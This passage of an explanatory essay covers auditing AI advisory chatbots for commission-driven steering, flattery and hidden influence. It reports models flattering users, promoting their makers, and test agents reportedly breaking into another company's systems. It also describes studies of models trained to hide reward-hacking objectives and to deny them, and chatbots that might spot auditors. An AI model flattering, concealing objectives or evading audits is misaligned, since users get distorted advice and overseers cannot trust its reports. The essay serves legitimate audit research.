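The models also differed from each other. Each country's score, from 0 to 1, reflected how many of its universities a model named and how highly those universities ranked. Gemma scored 0 for Germany and Australia, while Mistral scored 0.98 for Germany and 0.95 for Australia. A placement firm that built its chatbot on Gemma could therefore seem to be hiding German universities such as Munich when the underlying model never suggested any.

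When students added one sentence asking for regionally accessible universities, Mistral's score for Germany fell from 0.98 to zero, and Gemma's score for Australia rose from zero to 0.99. An auditor comparing two chatbots, or two versions of a system prompt, could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a sponsor.

Wealth also affected the recommendations. The universities Mistral recommended had an average ranking score of 0.96 for students who described themselves as high-class and 0.57 for those who described themselves as low-class, where 1 is the top of the ranking. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also treated richer customers differently, but there a sponsor stood to benefit. A difference in how a model treats rich and poor users is therefore not enough to establish steering.

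These models are now old and were small even in 2025, so the percentages probably don't describe current chatbots. Some of the skew may be reasonable, since American and British universities hold many of the top places in the ranking. But newer models have their own leanings, such as the preference for AI-related study and careers reported in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, so an auditor has to measure the skew again for each model and date. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand preferences, calls its panel of models "a dated specimen" from ten days in autumn 2026.

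### Comparing universities that suit the student equally

An outside auditor who knows some commission rates can test a placement firm's chatbot with universities that are equally suitable but pay agents different commissions. Suppose the auditor finds 200 pairs with similar fees, entry grades and graduate salaries, where one university pays agents 18 percent and the other 10 percent. If the chatbot picks the higher payer in 66 percent of the pairs, this looks like steering.

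But 50 percent is the wrong benchmark. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three commercial models and found that well-known brands completely dominated the recommendations when products looked identical. The advantage disappeared once the models had any information about quality. An auditor who chooses universities that look alike may therefore be testing the model when it relies most on fame.

A better benchmark is the same model without the firm's instructions and catalog. If that model picks the higher payer in 54 percent of the pairs, the excess is 12 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22. The result still doesn't prove that the firm told its chatbot to favor those universities. The firm may have more detailed descriptions of its best-paying partners, which would make them easier to recommend.

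The comparison can also miss real steering. Less prestigious Australian universities reportedly pay agents higher commission rates. If a chatbot is already biased toward famous universities and commission biases it toward less prestigious ones, the two effects can cancel out, and the auditor will find no link between payment and advice.

The auditor usually will not know the commission rates. An Australian regulator could learn more from institutions' reports on commissions, but these give only totals.

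Self-promotion is easier to study because companies' interest in their own products is well known. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for tasks such as coding and mathematics. They then compared the rankings with benchmark performance, their measure of how well each product suited the task. Models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five lists. OpenAI's models promoted themselves most.

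Betley and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their tests, Claude models favored Anthropic and GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI. The tasks were different, so a company's models may promote it in some situations and not others. Dubash and Friedler's measure also depends on the benchmarks, which may leave out things buyers care about, such as price. Their result shows that the model leans toward its own maker, but not whether the company intended this or the model learned it from its training text.

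*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses a test that can separate loyalty from knowledge. The researchers changed which model the system identified itself as, then asked it to rate technology built on that model or on another. If the ratings favor whichever model it was assigned to be, better knowledge of one company's products can't explain the preference. This is close to assigning sponsorship at random, because the researchers choose whose success counts as the model's own. The test doesn't show how the same model would treat a university that pays its operator.

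### When a commission changes

Sometimes a law or a contract changes a commission on a known date, which gives the auditor a natural experiment. Anagol and colleagues, for example, sent trained visitors to insurance agents before and after India's disclosure rule took effect in July 2010. An auditor could do the same with a chatbot, but would also need to ask a similar question for which the commission stayed the same, because the operator may have changed the model between the two dates.

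Australia's ban on transfer commissions, in force since the end of March 2026, could provide both. The ban covers a student who leaves her first course early, but not one who has finished a degree and is starting another. An auditor could have asked a recruiter's chatbot about the same master's program on behalf of two students in Australia, one who is a semester into a master's elsewhere and wants to move, and one who has just completed a bachelor's degree. The table shows what the auditor might have found. The design is a proposal, and the numbers are invented.

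| Student | Commission before and after the ban | College recommended before | College recommended after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave a master's early | Yes, then no | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Has finished a bachelor's | Yes, both times | 26% | 24% | −2 points |

The college's rate fell 2 points where the commission continued, perhaps because of a new model or a rise in fees. If the other student's rate would also have fallen 2 points had the commission continued, the commission accounts for the remaining 10 points. With 400 independent runs in each of the four cells, the interval is about 2 to 18 points. It is wider than in the randomized audit because the estimate combines the errors of four rates instead of two.

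The new visa rules are the main threat to this design, because they could lead even an honest advisor to recommend fewer transfers. The auditor could check this by putting the same questions to a chatbot whose operator never earned commission. If its recommendations of a transfer to the first student also fell by 10 points, the ban on commissions probably didn't cause the original drop.

If the advice didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret. Commission might never have influenced the chatbot, or colleges might have found other ways to pay, as regulators suspect. Firms might also have changed their chatbots before the deadline.

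Nobody can now question the chatbot as it was in March, so an auditor starting this study would need the operator's logs from before the ban, a preserved copy of the old system or a large collection of saved conversations. To study future changes, auditors could ask a fixed set of questions every week, so that they already have a record when a commission starts or stops.

OpenAI says ads in ChatGPT do not influence its answers. Because it has introduced ads in different countries at different times, an auditor could test this claim by recording answers in a country that is about to get ads and in one that is not, then comparing how the answers in each change after the ads start.

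An even better test may be possible if free users can still turn ads off, as they could at launch. An auditor could create many similar free accounts, turn ads off in a random half and ask the same questions in all of them. This would come close to the randomized audit without OpenAI's help, provided both halves got the same model. A difference in the answers would contradict OpenAI's promise, and finding none would be good evidence that showing ads does not change the answer in the same conversation. But the test would miss any effect of advertising revenue on how OpenAI trained the model, because both halves would get the same altered answers.

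Data collected without such a comparison are much weaker. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, from a company that sells search marketing software, covers 50,006 commercial search terms, of which 12,974 produced an ad. The answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63 percent of ad placements. That figure means little without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had not advertised. A rate of 5 percent without ads would give no sign of influence, while a rate of 1 percent would suggest that advertising may have increased citations.

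### What outsiders have learned from real chatbots

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*) audited the product advice people get from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. They took 117 questions about physical products from real chat logs and asked each one three times in every system. For ChatGPT and Gemini, they also sent each question through the developer interface (API), which other companies' software uses to query a model. They collected 1,536 responses in total.

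The table gives the main results. An overlap of 0 means two answers had no items in common, and 1 means their lists were identical.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in products when the question was repeated | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Overlap in cited websites between the app and the API | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |
| Expressed a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
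| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

Two lists of five products with an overlap of 0.18 share one or two items. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overviews answer. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a screenshot of ChatGPT recommending Melbourne is very weak evidence of steering, because the next answer to the same question might recommend Munich.

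The difference between the app and the API matters for most of the experiments on sponsorship because they sent their questions directly to models. It is also a reason to check that the chatbot an operator gives an auditor behaves like the one students use. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared only the sources that the two versions displayed, not the products they recommended, and could not confirm that the ChatGPT app and the API were running the same model.

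The audit did not test for steering, because the researchers had no information about payments and did not vary them. ChatGPT's habit of naming a personal favorite could make its advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show why ChatGPT chose that product. The audited questions were also about things like phones, but the researchers' larger collection of 2,528 questions has a category for courses and training, which they could audit next.

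A month earlier, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa had published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit that used 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers.

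Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. Over a difference of $40,000, that comes to 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the odds fall by more than half. The researchers found no significant link with race, though they cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

This audit is good evidence about who sees ads and where the ads appear. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) likewise describes it as a study of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. The audit can't show that OpenAI targets poorer people, because the accounts may have had different conversations or attracted different advertisers. The fact that ads are separate from answers also doesn't prove that advertising has no effect on the answers. To test that,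 researchers would have to compare answers from similar accounts with and without ads.

Simulated accounts can give clearer results if the auditor separates how a user behaves from what the company can see about her. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on the social network X with 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. They gave groups of accounts the same personality and changed only the age, gender or location that X could see. Averaged over all 14 personalities, these changes had little effect, but the effects varied by personality and sometimes went in opposite directions. A chatbot could similarly have an average S near zero while steering some students toward Melbourne and others away, so auditors should also report results for separate groups.

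The same method could show whether a chatbot gives different advice to students who seem richer or live in another country, but not whether commission is the reason, because the auditor would be changing the student's details rather than the commission.

European researchers may soon be able to learn more about how ChatGPT works internally. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now submit to independent audits and give researchers access to some data. These duties apply because of ChatGPT's size, so a recruiter with a much smaller chatbot could still keep the chatbot's payment records private.

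## How to test an AI advisor for flattery

An auditor can test for flattery without the operator's help, because the auditor only has to change one sentence in the request to change what the user seems to want.

### The mirrored test

Suppose two users describe the same job offer. Both work at a bank, have six months of savings, and could earn 20 percent more at a startup. One says she is leaning toward accepting and the other says she is leaning toward declining. The auditor sends many such pairs to the chatbot and calculates

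F = P(advises accepting | leans accept) − P(advises accepting | leans decline)

If the chatbot advises accepting in 70 percent of the first group's conversations and 35 percent of the second's, F is 35 percentage points. With 100 independent conversations in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 48 points.

The auditor should report the average of the two rates along with F, because very different advisors can have a low F. The table shows invented examples.

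| Advisor | Advises accepting, user leans accept | Advises accepting, user leans decline | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 52.5% |
| Favors startups | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 92.5% |
| Never gives a verdict | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Contradicts the user | 35% | 70% | −35 points | 52.5% |

Testing an advisor on only one side of a question can be misleading. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that a small Llama model agreed 90 percent of the time with users who said books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with users who said the opposite, so it was showing a stable preference for books, not flattery. On cats and dogs, however, it agreed with both sides.

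In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) ran a mirrored test of six models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models mostly followed the user's position, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the differences.

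A model's own view can also affect its advice without the user noticing. When the user leaned against the side the model picked in a forced choice, 46 percent of replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed with the model's pick. Of the replies that criticized the user's position, 85 percent did not mention that the model had a view.

### Ways of revealing a preference

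The closest existing test to the job example is in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, including whether to take a stable corporate job or join a startup. The test covered both options in every decision and allowed only yes-or-no answers, so it didn't need an AI judge.

When asked neutrally whether an option was the better choice, the models answered yes 48 percent of the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on" that option, the rate rose by an average of 24 points, to about 72 percent, whichever option the user had chosen. It rose in 105 of the 106 models. If a model agrees with 72 percent of the users who chose the startup and 72 percent of those who chose the corporate job, it can recommend the startup to at most 28 percent of the second group. F is therefore at least 72 − 28 = 44 points on average.

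The wording of the test question strongly affects the result. Ending the sentence with "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with the neutral question, and newer models resisted this phrase more than older ones. But the same models still agreed more with users who stated their preference outright, and nearly all agreed more with a tentative "maybe?" than with "right?". An auditor who used only "right?" might conclude that newer models had stopped flattering. Parikh recommends changing the wording with each new release, since developers may have trained their models on requests like the old ones.

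These answers were single words, and half the decisions were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat. An audit of career advice should let the chatbot answer at length.

### When a leaning is useful information

The main difficulty with the mirrored test is that part of F may reflect good advice. Someone who leans toward accepting probably cares more about interesting work, or less about security, than someone who leans toward declining, and a good career counselor would take that into account. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that flattery requires a cue from the user, a shift toward the user and a worse answer. F measures the shift in response to a cue, but not whether the answer is worse.

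One remedy is to have both users state the same preferences. For example, both could say that they would give up some pay for interesting work but must keep at least three months of savings. The chatbot can then infer much less from each user's leaning about what that user wants. If F falls from 35 to 20 points, the 15-point drop probably came from removing reasonable guesses about what each user wanted. The leaning might still reflect an unease that the user hasn't put into words. The auditor can reduce this problem by having both users say that they formed their leaning before they read the terms of the offer.

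The auditor can also ask questions with a known answer. Suppose both users care only about money, and the new job pays $6,000 more but adds $9,000 in commuting costs. Neither should accept, so any difference in the advice they get is a fault. The auditor can also ask how likely the startup is to run out of money within a year, which doesn't depend on whether the user hopes to work there. If the chatbot gives a lower estimate to the user who wants the job, it is flattering her, even if nobody knows the true figure.

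Researchers have built similar checks into larger tests. *DLawBench* (2026) compares AI legal consultations with court records and finds that models can accept a client's one-sided story and build legal arguments on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give each of a user's claims a label, such as valid, invalid or contested, and count agreement as a fault only when the claim needed correcting. Their automatic grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 92 percent of 299 replies.

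Tests that use questions with known answers can miss some flattery, because a chatbot that is firm when the answer is clear may still flatter someone whose decision is a close call.

For close calls, the auditor can give the same pairs to human advisors who gain nothing from either choice. If they advise accepting in 60 percent of cases when the user leans that way and 45 percent when she doesn't, their F is 15 points and the chatbot's excess is 20 points. This comparison assumes that the human advisors respond to the user's leaning by about the right amount, but they may flatter too, as the Indian insurance agents did.

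### Pushback, praise and missing risks

A chatbot may give frank advice at first and abandon it when the user objects. To test this, the auditor waits until the chatbot has advised against the job and then sends one of two replies. The first is an objection with no new information, such as "You're being too negative." The second gives a good reason to reconsider, such as proof that the startup has just raised three years of funding. The chatbot should keep its advice after the first reply and reconsider it after the second.

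*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had no room to finish reasoning, giving in to the user and correcting a real mistake behaved like a single tendency to change the answer. When models could reply in full, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. Auditors who allow only one-word replies to pushback could therefore misjudge a chatbot that would have corrected itself for good reasons.

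Praise should be tested separately from advice, because a chatbot can advise against the job and still tell the user that her weak application letter is excellent. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses a test that presents the same piece of work several times, with the user saying each time that she wrote it, didn't write it, likes it or dislikes it. Suppose recruiters rate a letter 4 out of 10. If the chatbot gives it 5 when the user says a stranger wrote it and 7 when she says she did, the 2-point difference is flattery, and the extra point above the recruiters' rating in both cases is leniency toward everyone.

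*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) judges praise against the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. On moral reasoning tasks, it found excessive praise from GPT-5.4 in 53.9 percent of cases and from DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7 percent. Mild cases are harder to judge. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback on statistics exams that began with "Good work" even when the answer was wrong or incomplete. That opening could be flattery or ordinary encouragement.

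A chatbot can also flatter by leaving out a serious risk. The auditor should list the risks in each case before reading any replies. For the startup, these might include four months of remaining cash and a contract that bars the user from working for competitors. If the chatbot mentions the cash problem to 90 percent of users who lean toward declining but only 60 percent of those who lean toward accepting, it is omitting the warning more often for the people who most need it. This might not show up in F if the final recommendations stay the same.

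*IatroBench* (2026) sets a precedent in medicine by measuring what models leave out of their advice. It cites an evaluation of 31 models by Wu and colleagues (2025, not the team behind the flight experiments), in which omissions made up 76.6 percent of the models' clinical errors. For other large decisions, an auditor could start from the questions in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025), which are about quitting a job or having a child. The auditor would need to add a mirrored version and a list of risks for most of them.

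### Anthropic's study of Claude

All of these tests use invented users. A company that runs a chatbot can also measure flattery in real conversations, as Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) did. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Software identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 26 percent were about careers and 11 percent were about personal finance.

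An automatic classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9 percent of all conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 percent of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the conversations with flattery.

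Claude flattered users in 18 percent of conversations where they pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. (Users pushed back in roughly 16 percent of conversations, so these figures imply an overall rate slightly above 10 percent, which doesn't quite match the reported one.) Pushback may have caused some of the difference, but people who push back may also bring more one-sided stories or ask about more emotional subjects. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding an objection to a random half of otherwise identical conversations.

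The 9 percent can't be compared with F, because each real user had only one leaning. It also depends heavily on the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier caught 80 percent of flattering conversations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, the true rate would be about 5 percent. If it caught only half and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, the true rate would be about 16 percent.

### The stress test and its limits

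Anthropic used the patterns it found to create fictional conversations about relationships for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. For each conversation, the model wrote two replies, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for the model.

To test the result, Anthropic collected real conversations in which older Claude models had flattered users, who had then shared the conversations through its feedback button. It gave the new model part of each conversation as though the new model had written the earlier replies. This makes frankness harder, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on their writing.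 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flattered the user excessively, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

Anthropic's test may exaggerate the improvement because it used conversations in which older models had already failed. These conversations probably overrepresent the older models' particular weaknesses, so a new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would look better on this test. Mirrored cases written before anyone had seen either model's answers would be fairer. Anthropic also acknowledges that many things changed between models, so it can't determine how much the new training data contributed.

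A larger problem is that Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the model and used its own models to grade the results. If Claude tends to rate a certain kind of reassurance as proportionate, that tendency may lead the advisor to produce it and the classifier to miss it. Training with Claude as the grader could then teach the new model to give answers that Claude rates as frank, even if they are not. Anthropic checked only a small number of the grades by hand, all from conversations that users had allowed it to review.

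ThePrint, an Indian news site, commented that Anthropic was measuring itself against its own benchmark and publishing the score. Publication counts in the study's favor, since a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish a rate of 38 percent. Outsiders could check the result by having people and another company's model grade a sample that users had agreed to share.

### Independent benchmarks

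*ELEPHANT* (2025) is a widely used public benchmark of flattery in personal advice, and later researchers have adapted parts of it. On Reddit posts like those Cheng and colleagues used, between 18 and 65 percent of replies wrongly cleared the writer of blame, depending on the model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes two other useful features: human replies scored by the same judge, and 1,591 pairs of posts in which the second retells the conflict from the other person's side. These pairs make it easier to tell flattery from legitimate tailoring, because who was at fault shouldn't depend on who is asking.

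In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used *ELEPHANT* to compare consumer apps with the APIs that most researchers test. The table gives the share of results they classified as flattering, combined across four measures.

| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
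| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models flattered more in the app, so an auditor should test the version that people use. The rates are high partly because the definition of flattery is broad and includes softened criticism and sympathy that may be appropriate. Model rankings can also differ between benchmarks. Klem and Peters cite a case in which Gemini ranked most flattering on a test of factual agreement and least flattering on *ELEPHANT*.

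*ELEPHANT* scores single replies, but flattery often appears later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight recent models, adapting the pressure to the model's replies. The subjects included careers, money and relationships. Failure rates across the 390 flattery scenarios ranged from 26 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6-Astra at 27 percent. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply.

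These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 9 percent, but Anthropic's figure could still be right. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote their scenarios to provoke flattery and favored versions that another model had failed, while most of Anthropic's users were not trying to wear Claude down.

### Models that disagree too much

A developer can lower a model's flattery scores on some tests by making it disagree with everyone. In the paired conflicts, Klem and Peters counted a model as flattering only if it cleared both people of blame, so a model that blamed both would get a perfect score. DeepSeek cleared both in 82 percent of pairs through the API and 43 percent in the app. The app may have been more consistent, as they suggest, or it may have blamed people more often.

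Training a model to resist flattery can also make it less willing to accept valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small models to keep correct answers when users objected without evidence. On a fact-checking task, one Llama model gave in 33 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. Training models to resist baseless objections and accept good evidence at the same time only partly fixed this. When Buchan altered a model's internal activity to reduce flattery, the model's agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20 percent.

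Instructions can make a model franker but also colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its failure rate on flattery fell from 64 to 7 percent. But in separate scenarios that tested whether it responded properly to users' feelings and circumstances, its failure rate rose from 5.5 to 42 percent. A prompt that also asked for warmth reduced flattery failures to 25 percent without that increase, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test.

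Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that telling a model not to flatter can backfire. They got better results by having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, which is close to running the mirrored test inside a single reply. This method reduced flattery to almost zero in six models without making them ignore real evidence.

An audit should therefore include users who are leaning toward the clearly better choice. If the startup offers better pay, more security and the work the user wants, a chatbot that talks her out of accepting has given bad advice, even if it sounds independent.

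## How to find commercial influence that the answers do not show

A placement firm's chatbot could do well on tests of steering and flattery and still never mention the best option to a student. Its answers may not reveal a university missing from the catalog, a payment the auditor doesn't know about, an instruction that applies only to some students, or a preference the model acquired in training. Qiu and Mei point out that users cannot discount influence they do not perceive. An auditor who sees only conversations can miss it too, so the operator's records are more useful.

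| Hidden influence | Records to inspect | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| An option missing from the catalog | The full catalog, with dates of additions and removals | Suitable programs that it lacks |
| An unknown payment | The schedule of commissions and bonuses, contracts, and logs of paid placements | Payments that coincide with changes in the advice |
| An instruction for some users only | Dated system prompts, and the rules for who gets which | Wording that favors a partner, and whom it reaches |
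| A preference trained into the model | Training data, training objectives and notes on rejected models | Examples or rewards that favor a seller |

### Counting the missing programs

Suppose the auditor wants to know how much of the market the chatbot covers for the student from Dhaka. Someone with no stake in the result lists every master's program in data science that meets the student's stated requirements, such as teaching in English and fees below her limit. This person works from public registers and universities' own pages, and finishes the list before anyone looks at the firm's catalog. If the list has 40 programs and the chatbot can name 18 of them, its coverage is 45 percent.

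An auditor can look the programs up in the catalog or, without access to it, question the chatbot many times. A program that the chatbot names in 5 percent of its answers still has about a 5 percent chance of being absent from 60 answers in a row. The auditor should also ask about each program by name, because the model may be able to describe Munich in detail from its training and still never suggest it.

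Low coverage doesn't prove steering. A counselor who knows 18 programs well may be more useful than one who has heard of all 40. The auditor learns more by checking which programs are missing than how many. In this invented example, half of the 40 programs pay commission, and two firms have the same coverage.

| Programs the chatbot can name | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 that pay commission | 16 | 9 |
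| Of the 20 that pay nothing | 2 | 9 |
| Coverage of all 40 | 45% | 45% |

Firm B probably has a small or outdated catalog. If commission had nothing to do with which programs firm A covers, a split at least this favorable to the paying programs would happen by chance about once in 120,000 times. That doesn't prove firm A left the others out on purpose, since it may have more information about its partners.

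### Payments and selective instructions

To find unknown payments, the auditor needs the rates and bonuses for each university, not just the totals that Australian institutions report to their government. The request should also cover payments to the firm's owners and sister companies. Outsiders can't reconstruct this from what the chatbot displays. Pouryousef and colleagues checked the ads they had found in tool results against EasyList, a list that ad blockers use, and it matched only 4.5 percent of them. Many of the links began on the server owner's site or led straight to a shop, with a commission code attached. Even these researchers could not verify that anyone had been paid.

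Selective instructions are hard to find by asking the chatbot questions. Suppose the firm tells its chatbot to push Melbourne only when a student mentions savings above A$150,000, which 3 percent of students do. Among those students, the instruction raises recommendations of Melbourne by 40 percentage points. The average effect across all students is then 1.2 points. An auditor who tested the chatbot with typical student profiles would need about 20,000 conversations in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect, while someone reading the system prompt would find the instruction in minutes.

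The firm could also recognize the auditor's accounts and give them a clean prompt, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests. The auditor therefore needs to know which prompt real students got on which date. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI audits, adds that deep access is not enough if nobody can vouch that the records are genuine. A firm could fabricate a harmless prompt history just before an inspection. Depositing each new prompt with a regulator on the day it takes effect would make that much harder.

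Whether an audit needs more conversations or better access depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated both kinds of audit on small models that sort inputs into two classes. In one, a neural network acting as the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which, like the steering measure S, is a difference between two averages. More queries and a larger auditing network reduced the error considerably, while access to the model's internal activity usually helped little.

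In the other simulation, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess, however many answers they saw. With full access to the model's internals, the auditor rated a false report as more suspicious than an honest one about 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These models were tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about chatbots, but the contrast makes sense because collecting more answers helps an auditor measure a difference in the answers but doesn't help if the answers are fake.

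### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A preference that comes from training may not appear in any prompt or payment record. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether auditors can find one. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

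Access seems to have mattered a great deal. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only question the model through an API did not. But only one team was limited to the API, so its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck. It is also unclear whether the weights or the training data helped more.

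In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it when asked. The behaviors included flattery, self-promotion and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. They counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

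| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the investigator's software had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages that the model itself had written | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

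The investigator could reliably find flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. Chat rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. But when the software made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might reveal a preference that affected only wealthy students.

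The hardest models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An operator that wanted to hide a preference could train its model the same way.

In *AuditBench*, tools that examined the models' internals did worse overall than the best text-only methods, which seems to conflict with the four teams' result. One possible explanation is that the training data helped those teams most. The best text-only methods worked partly by getting a model to reproduce material like its training data, and they were much less effective on models that had not been trained on documents describing their behavior. If this explanation is right, an auditor should ask for the training records before the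 weights. The text-only methods also require more control over the model than a public chatbot usually allows, so the operator would still have to cooperate.

Detectors that look for lies in a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. In a third simulation by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with full access and plenty of data scored 0.99 at separating honest replies from the kind of lies they had trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged only 0.67 on other kinds of lies, so an auditor shouldn't clear a chatbot just because such a detector finds nothing.

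An auditor also shouldn't condemn a model because an investigator suspects something. An investigator gets ten guesses per run, so most of its suspicions may be wrong even when it succeeds. But the auditor of a placement firm has a narrower question than these investigators did, which is whether the model favors universities that pay. The auditor can test a suspicion that it does directly with a paired test. If the firm bought its model from a developer such as OpenAI, it won't have the original training records, but it will have records of any further training it did and of the other models it tried.

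### Who should see the records

A regulator may be able to compel a firm to hand over its records, but may lack people who can test a model. Accredited auditors can develop that skill, but they need clients, so they may gain from a favorable result. University researchers have less to gain from one, but a firm can usually refuse them access. It would make sense for the regulator to obtain the payment records and appoint an auditor to test the system, while researchers run coverage tests from outside and publish the results.

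What an outside inspection can find depends on the terms of access. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under similar terms, a placement firm could agree only to questions about accuracy and avoid discussing commissions.

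In September, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried about trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the company remove narrowly defined sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps control of the report and tells readers whether the missing parts affect its conclusions.

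A placement firm has fewer secrets to protect than the developer of a leading model. It would mainly want to keep its commission rates and system prompt from competitors, and a public report can leave both out. The auditor could publish S, the coverage of paying and non-paying universities, and a list of any records the firm withheld. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. Otherwise, a firm could benefit from hiding a bad record.

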